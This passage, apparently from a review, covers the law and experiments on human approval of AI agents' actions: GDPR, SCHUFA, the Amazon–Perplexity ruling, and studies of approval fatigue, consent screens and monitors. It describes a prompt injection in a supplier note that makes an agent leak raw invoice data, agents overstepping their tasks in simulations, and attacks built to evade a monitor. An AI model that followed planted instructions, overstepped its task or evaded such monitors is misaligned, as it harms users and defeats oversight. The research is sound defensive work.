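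Article 7(2) therefore does not forbid the hospital's bundled approval. The article regulates how a controller asks people for consent to process their own data, and the GDPR has no equivalent rule for the prompts a controller shows its staff. An employer may let staff approve four internal decisions with one button if it can show that each was lawful.

The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer, so it regards consent as a doubtful basis for most uses of staff data. An office worker who clicks "Allow" when the company's agent asks to read her mailbox has probably not given valid consent for her own messages, and she has given none on behalf of the people who wrote to her.

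### When a human step makes a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruitment without human intervention. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that keeps the word "solely" but makes clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

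Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a controller might try to avoid it by having an employee click "Approve". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and someone who routinely applies automated results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

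In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part was much more than symbolic. The case is useful because it concerned a real review team and because Uber had to produce the evidence and could not rely merely on having a human step.

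The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also maintained that only its customers made decisions.

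The court asked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated and whether it affected OQ significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, and the referring German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Because lenders "draw strongly" on the score, the court held that the score was the automated decision.

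The court's main argument was that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had supposedly decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling made such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and left the German judges to determine whether national law supplied one.

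Applied to agents, *SCHUFA* means that human approval at the end of a process may come too late to make the decision a human one. Suppose one company's agent ranks job applicants, and a manager at another company approves the top five, almost never departing from the ranking. The ranking could then count as the decision to reject the other applicants. How far this extends is unsettled, because the court gave no figure for how often a human must disagree and relied on the German court's finding about what banks did. The ruling applies only to decisions with serious effects, so it would not cover an agent's request to edit a file, and probably not an invitation to join a medical study.

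### California's test and the problem of agreement

California set out its test in regulations under its consumer privacy law. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that uses such technology must give notice in advance, explain its use on request and usually let people opt out. In some cases it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

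The rules do not cover technology if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. On eligibility, the hospital's coordinator would not meet the first two conditions, because the prompt showed only a number.

An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. The California rule now differs from *SCHUFA* mainly in how it treats reliance on a score. A California loan officer who analyses a score properly has made a human decision even if she relies on it heavily, whereas in the EU heavy reliance may be enough to make the score the decision.

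Both approaches face a problem of evidence. Suppose a lender's software is wrong in 2% of cases and a careful reviewer catches half of the errors. The careful reviewer agrees with the software 99% of the time, while a colleague who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. On a literal reading of *SCHUFA*, both follow the software in almost all cases. California's test would distinguish them, but only with evidence of what each read. The record of outcomes would not help much, because the careful reviewer has about a 5% chance of overruling nothing in 300 cases.

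### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its requirements for human oversight apply before anything has gone wrong. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

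Article 26(2) places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. This comes close to requiring effective authority, but the article does not mention time for review. A regulator could perhaps treat time as part of "support". Otherwise a deployer could comply by appointing a trained reviewer with full power to refuse, even if it sent her forty requests an hour.

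Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. Those uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards not being ready.

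Most everyday agents will remain outside these articles even then. A programming assistant or an email agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the Act does not generally require a person to approve each action.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watchlist, is an exception. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that a second person who merely countersigns the first one's finding would not satisfy the rule. It also notes exemptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

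| Source of the test | What must be true of the human step | Decisions or systems covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | The reviewer can change the decision, is competent and considers all relevant data | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The article applies |
| *SCHUFA* | Whoever receives an automated score does not "draw strongly" on it | The same decisions, including scores passed to another company | Binding interpretation of Article 22 |
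| California regulations | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | The overseer has competence, training, authority and support, and can override or stop the system | High-risk AI systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

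### Contracts that software makes

Whether a person really decided matters less in American contract law, which is mainly concerned with whether a deal exists and whom it binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, with New York the main exception. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If a company's automated purchasing agent orders paper from a supplier's sales software, neither company can escape the contract on the ground that no employee knew of the order. The drafters' official comment explains that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine".

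Section 14 removes one objection to the contract and leaves the terms to the rest of contract law. Someone must still show that the software's act was attributable to the person. The federal E-SIGN Act states this condition explicitly by protecting contracts formed by electronic agents only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, a proposal for recording the terms that agents accept, reads section 14 as binding the human principal even without their awareness. This is often the result, but it does not follow from the section alone.

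Section 14 also covers a person who deals with the other side's software. A contract can arise if she does something she is free to refuse to do and knows, or has reason to know, that it will complete the transaction. "Reason to know" is an objective standard. A buyer who presses "Place order" without looking has formed a contract, because a reasonable person would have understood what the button did.

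An approval screen can leave the user with less legal protection. Under section 10 of UETA, someone who mistakenly orders 110 chairs instead of 11 from a seller's automated system may cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the mistake promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for the goods, and not have benefited from them. If the seller showed her a confirmation page, she loses this protection, whether or not she read it. The rule covers an individual's own error when dealing with someone else's software, so it does not clearly protect a buyer whose own agent typed 110.

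### Amazon v. Perplexity: the March injunction

UETA covers whether software can commit a person to a deal, while Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raised the question of who enters a website when an agent shops there for a customer. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can browse shops and buy things at the user's direction. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Comet did not identify the Assistant to Amazon as an agent. Doing so would have allowed Amazon to block it.

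Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For this kind of civil claim under the CFAA, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. It must also show at least $5,000 in losses over a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, the order also required Perplexity to delete customer data its agent had collected from those accounts. The two-permission standard that Pattison and colleagues described comes from this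 early ruling.

The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that case established that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. If the company continues after a formal demand to stop, its access is unauthorised. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a critique of the March order, objected that the judge had not considered whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant using delegated credentials, or whether agency law mattered.

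The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had paused it during the appeal. When three judges heard the case in June, one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. Another, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

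### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026 the judges unanimously lifted the injunction without deciding whether the customer's permission was enough. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon would probably fail at an earlier step, because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers.

The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of it. Because Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions, the judges did not think they had entered Amazon's servers.

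The Assistant did navigate the site, but the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. It held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left only the customer, so the court concluded that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers".

Neither side's preferred precedent fitted the case well. Amazon cited *Power Ventures*, but the court there had assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only authorisation. Perplexity cited a case about a browser extension that passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to users, but the Assistant does more than record. The judges instead relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading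 of the statute could make its customers accomplices to a crime.

The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For instance, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered this too abstract an injury to Amazon's reputation.

Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in these two laws, on the facts then before the court, and said it does not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely might itself gain access. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court predicted who would win and did not finally decide the case.

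Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the court's August ruling, as Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reported that month. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stood.

### How the architecture decides whose act it is

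The law firm Ropes & Gray concludes that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built its product. A rival agent might instead run in a browser on its developer's servers and log in to Amazon from there with the customer's password. The developer's computers would then be in direct contact with Amazon's, much as Judge Tung's key analogy suggests. *Power Ventures* remains good law, so the developer might well need Amazon's authorisation too. Yet the customer could see the same prompt in both products, "Buy this kettle for $40?", and give the same yes, even though the request would reach Amazon by a different route.

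The Ninth Circuit held that, on these facts, only the user was entering the site. The March order's rule that an agent needs two permissions therefore no longer has force, but the court did not hold the opposite, that a user can authorise an agent to enter a site against the owner's wishes.

This protects Perplexity but may expose its customers to liability. In a footnote, Smith observed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that those terms address people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". A customer might therefore breach them by switching the Assistant on. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make such customers criminals, but they did not rule on any claim against a customer.

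A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. According to Ropes & Gray, the data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

In comments appended to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do to help their users. He suggests that a company whose help crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" would become the legally relevant actor. He draws a comparison with an older copyright case about a remote video recorder, in which the court held that the viewer who pressed the button made the copy, even though the cable company owned the equipment.

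### What the approver understood

In each of these American cases, the court could assign the act without examining what the person was thinking at each step. The Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the one entering Amazon without examining whether she watched the Assistant, approved its individual actions or knew that it sent screenshots to Perplexity. Under UETA, courts look at what a buyer had reason to know. European law comes closer to examining the approver's actual thinking, but mostly through evidence an outsider can check, such as training, authority and how often a reviewer departs from the machine's output.

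Kadaboina describes how a legally careful record of acceptance may be little evidence that users understood the terms. He once built a system for a consumer technology company that stored every user's acceptance of its terms, linked to the exact version of the document and to that user's previous acceptance. The records were meant to prove in any dispute what a user had accepted and when. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, though he gives no sample size and does not name the company. The company's legal position would hardly have changed if users had taken ten minutes, because people are usually bound by terms they accept without reading.

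## Experiments with human approvers

Courts can usually decide whose act an approval was without finding out how carefully the person reviewed the request. Experimenters can measure that care by mixing requests that people should refuse into ordinary ones and counting the refusals. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people approved many requests they should have refused. The number varied widely, probably depending on what the screen showed and how often a request was bad.

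### One dangerous command

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects in it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

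143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and allowed 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, adding a person's review to the model's would have stopped almost no extra commands. If either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the model were probably harder for people to recognise too.

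Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Randomizing when the command appeared would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the timing or how many testers were in the late group. If that group had 100 testers, the 5% would represent about five refusals.

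The artificial setting could bias the result either way. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompts, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It is also unclear how much programming the testers knew, since the article calls them "professional testers" and its chart calls them "paid developers". The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a programmer would refuse such a command on her own machine. It is much better evidence that a visible danger and a working refuse button are not enough to make most people refuse.

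Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the test on 7 August 2026, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default a week later for most individual and team plans. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had already warned that manual approval leads to "approval fatigue" and presented auto mode as a remedy. More seriously, the August article doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked safe commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The nearest figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, but this doesn't show how many of the denials were right.

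In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### A permitted step in a forbidden task

Anthropic's testers could recognise the danger from the command itself. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put raw invoice rows into a file that should hold only summary totals. The request to send that file to the auditor, by contrast, looks harmless, because only the file's history makes the transfer forbidden. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which is visible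 in the request.

One experiment compared four approval screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the second added the tool's exact inputs. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log.

The fourth screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of approval. It displayed the user's restriction verbatim and listed the tool, file and recipient. A statement directly above the buttons showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor, with links to the supporting log entries. The screen did not indicate that the transfer broke the user's rule, so the reviewer still had to make that judgement.

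Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, took part. Twenty used each screen, and each person made twelve decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
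| Full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Compared with the plain prompt, the log more than doubled the time per decision, and participants found both the log and the ledger much more demanding.

Rearranging the facts was followed by only ten fewer unsafe approvals out of 120, and it is uncertain whether the rearrangement caused the drop. Each person judged only six unsafe requests, so replacing two people who approve everything with two who refuse everything would change the count by twelve. After adjusting for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability if their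 model is right, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even if every decision had come from a different person, the sample would have been too small to establish whether the ledger helped, because a simple calculation on the raw counts gives a range from about 20 points lower to 3 higher. They had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

The ledger also did not help when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the log and the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe a chain of several files.

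People gave 37 fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger than with the plain prompt, but also seven fewer legitimate ones. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. If only one in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, then out of 10,000 requests the ledger would stop about 31 more unsafe ones than the plain prompt and block about 580 more legitimate ones. Between the log and the ledger, the adjusted fall in legitimate approvals was 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5, so the study cannot rule out a substantial fall.

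People would probably behave differently outside the study. With the plain prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks and the people differed, but so did how often requests were unsafe, and someone who finds a problem in every second request has good reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that later studies vary the rate of violations.

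### The monitor behind the ledger

The volunteers always saw correct statements about consequences. In real use, software would have to work them out, so Hossain and colleagues built a monitor and tested it separately, without participants. It records the tool calls that the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own description of its work. It also tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a file *z′* after reading inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the monitor applies the rule

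*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

where *L* is the set of sources from which an item may derive. The new file inherits every source of everything that went into it, whether or not the agent copied the content. A legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw invoice rows, so the monitor has to take account of what the agent did to the data as well as where it came from. It then compares the likely effect of the next action with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

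The monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, so the cumulative violations, which are hard for people to catch, were also harder for the monitor. The 120 violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so the test was less varied than one with 120 separate scenarios.

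Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone, including those it marked "unknown". They tested two agents running small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are far weaker than current leading models. Out of 120 attacks on each agent, the number that led to an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 for the Llama agent and from 58 to 7 for the Qwen agent. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

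This protection depends on complete records. When the log was missing some tool activity, the monitor caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. The monitor caught 75.0% when attacks were designed to evade it. If it misses a violation, the ledger may show a false reassurance. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice, and Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be studied next.

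### Rules set in advance

A person could avoid judging each request by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of inbox chores, a trip to the airport and evening planning. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

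One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. In a second group of 44, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, to the person. The remaining 35 people first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

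The group with standing rules blocked 39.6% of out-of-task actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on each action individually and 53.9% for the group with automated review. After adjustment, the standing-rules group was 20.1 percentage points below the individual-approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its 14.5-point gap from the automated-review group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The 53.9% can't be compared with auto mode's 89% in Anthropic's test, because here people, rather than the model, made the final decision on every out-of-task action.

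Standing rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision until the action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The seven out-of-task actions came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 when asked, so 148 ran in total.

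| Out-of-task action | Approved by the group asked about every action | Approved by the automated-review group | Approved by the standing-rules group, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
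| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference in these rates comes from who was asked. Someone who chose "never" for private information did not see a prompt about private messages, so the people left to answer it were more willing to say yes. But a gap remains when every action under a "never" rule is counted as a refusal and every action under an "allow" rule as an approval. By that count, the group that set rules let through 60% of out-of-task actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. People may have felt safer after setting rules and checked less, but the study did not test that.

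Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, they said what they would want in eight short examples. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" to an out-of-task action and later received a prompt about it. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. Yan notes that they may simply have reconsidered once they saw the particular case.

A user may also have good reason to approve something outside the original task. If she wants the lounge pass and is spending her own money, her approval extends the agent's scope and is not a mistake. Yan recognises this by separating what the task required from what the person preferred. The count of blocked actions is therefore a better measure of how far people held the agent to its original task than of whether they decided well. Private messages are different because other people wrote some of them,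 and the user cannot consent for those people.

The participants had no real money or data at stake. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Only 16 of the 94 people in the original sample set rules, and in that sample the gap between standing rules and individual approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They saved about 13 seconds after counting the time spent writing the rules, but that estimate was too uncertain to establish a real saving. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

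### When to ask

In a long task, the timing of an approval step affects how much work a mistake can spoil and how much the person has to check at once. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, the participants usually went back to the start, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

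Their model chooses check points that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time from there to the end is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*Dₘ* + *Fₘ* + *Rₘ* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time the check takes, and *V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. If step *m* is the first wrong one, the user spends *Dₘ* finding it and *Fₘ* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *Rₘ* redoing steps *m* to *j*. Work then continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best schedule.

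In Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the simulated agent had eight steps and an assumed 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it would complete all eight correctly only 34% of the time. Redoing a step took 20 seconds, so if the first step was wrong and the user found out at the end, the agent needed 160 seconds to redo the work. A check after step four would have cut that to 80 seconds but interrupted the user one more time.

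Forty-eight people from a university community then tried shopping, image editing and a cooking video game, once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% of the time when the researchers had placed the error early and 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. Each check took 38% less time on average, since people had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred scheduled checks.

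These results concern efficiency, and the model assumes that people notice an error whenever they check. Participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers missed far more. The assumption matters because, after each check, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. If the user approves a faulty step halfway through, she will later look for the cause only in the second half. An early check done badly could therefore be worse than none.

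The model also measures only time, so a more reliable agent would get fewer checks even if its rare mistakes were serious, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and possibly requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

### Displays that make people surer

Better timing doesn't help much if people can't find the error once they look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

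In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct total.

The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One participant wrote that she could have followed a similar process herself.

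In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with links to the agent's log and screenshots. The display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. When they correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display (37 of 48 judgements) and 72.9% with the log (35 of 48).

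That small gain of two correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people using the ordinary log had rejected. The reported averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence in it rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

With so few people, the estimates are rough. The interval for the time saved on recognised errors includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. A plausible cause of that rise is that the researchers made the new display follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a green tick. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed takes its facts from a separate recorder, which should avoid this mistake. Their volunteers' confidence also matched their accuracy better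 with the ledger than with the log.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants checked the agents' work, but their checks did not uncover the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A record of how long a reviewer spent and which files she opened would therefore be weak evidence that she had checked the right thing.

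### One question or several

No experiment with AI agents seems to have compared one bundled question with the same questions asked separately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came close by displaying each requirement on its own line, but they still asked a single question about whether the whole result was correct. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a survey with 20 permission decisions, five of which included data that the task did not need, but the survey was not designed to make this comparison either. Research on cookie banners or medical consent forms may offer closer comparisons, though the people in those studies were usually deciding about their own data or treatment.

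Existing results suggest opposite predictions about whether asking the hospital coordinator for the four judgements separately would help. A separate question about data use would at least draw attention to it, and Hossain and colleagues found far fewer unsafe approvals when people saw the relevant facts. But at four clicks per request, the coordinator would pass 50 after thirteen requests, and Anthropic's testers refused very little after that many prompts. Four questions on one screen may be less tiring than four interruptions, but nobody has measured this.

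The existing studies also do not make clear why people refused. Hossain and colleagues counted a refusal of an unsafe request as correct whether the person had noticed the forbidden data or just distrusted the agent. Comprehension scores improved on average, but the researchers do not report which refusals were based on noticing the forbidden data.

In all five main studies, one person had the right to decide the whole request, so the studies cannot show whether someone with authority over only part of it would leave the rest unanswered, pass it to a colleague or click "Approve" anyway. Yan's participants could choose "never" for a whole category but could not say that a decision belonged to someone else.

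A direct test would give every participant the same facts and vary only the form of the answer. Otherwise, an improvement could come from extra information, which accounts for most of the gain in the ledger study. The test would also need more people than the 20 Hossain and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the log and the ledger, researchers would need about 455 decisions on unsafe requests in each group. At six decisions per person, each group would need at least 76 people, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

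## How people approve agents' work in practice

A company can count how often people approve an agent's commands in everyday use, but it can't easily measure how often they should have refused, because nobody plants dangerous commands among the ordinary ones. According to Anthropic's August 2026 article, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. In March, Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. The two prompt figures suggest that refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but they may not be comparable because Anthropic gives no dates or sample size for either.

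### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone is consistent with both explanations. If 30 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random. On average, the second reviewer stops only about one of the bad requests.

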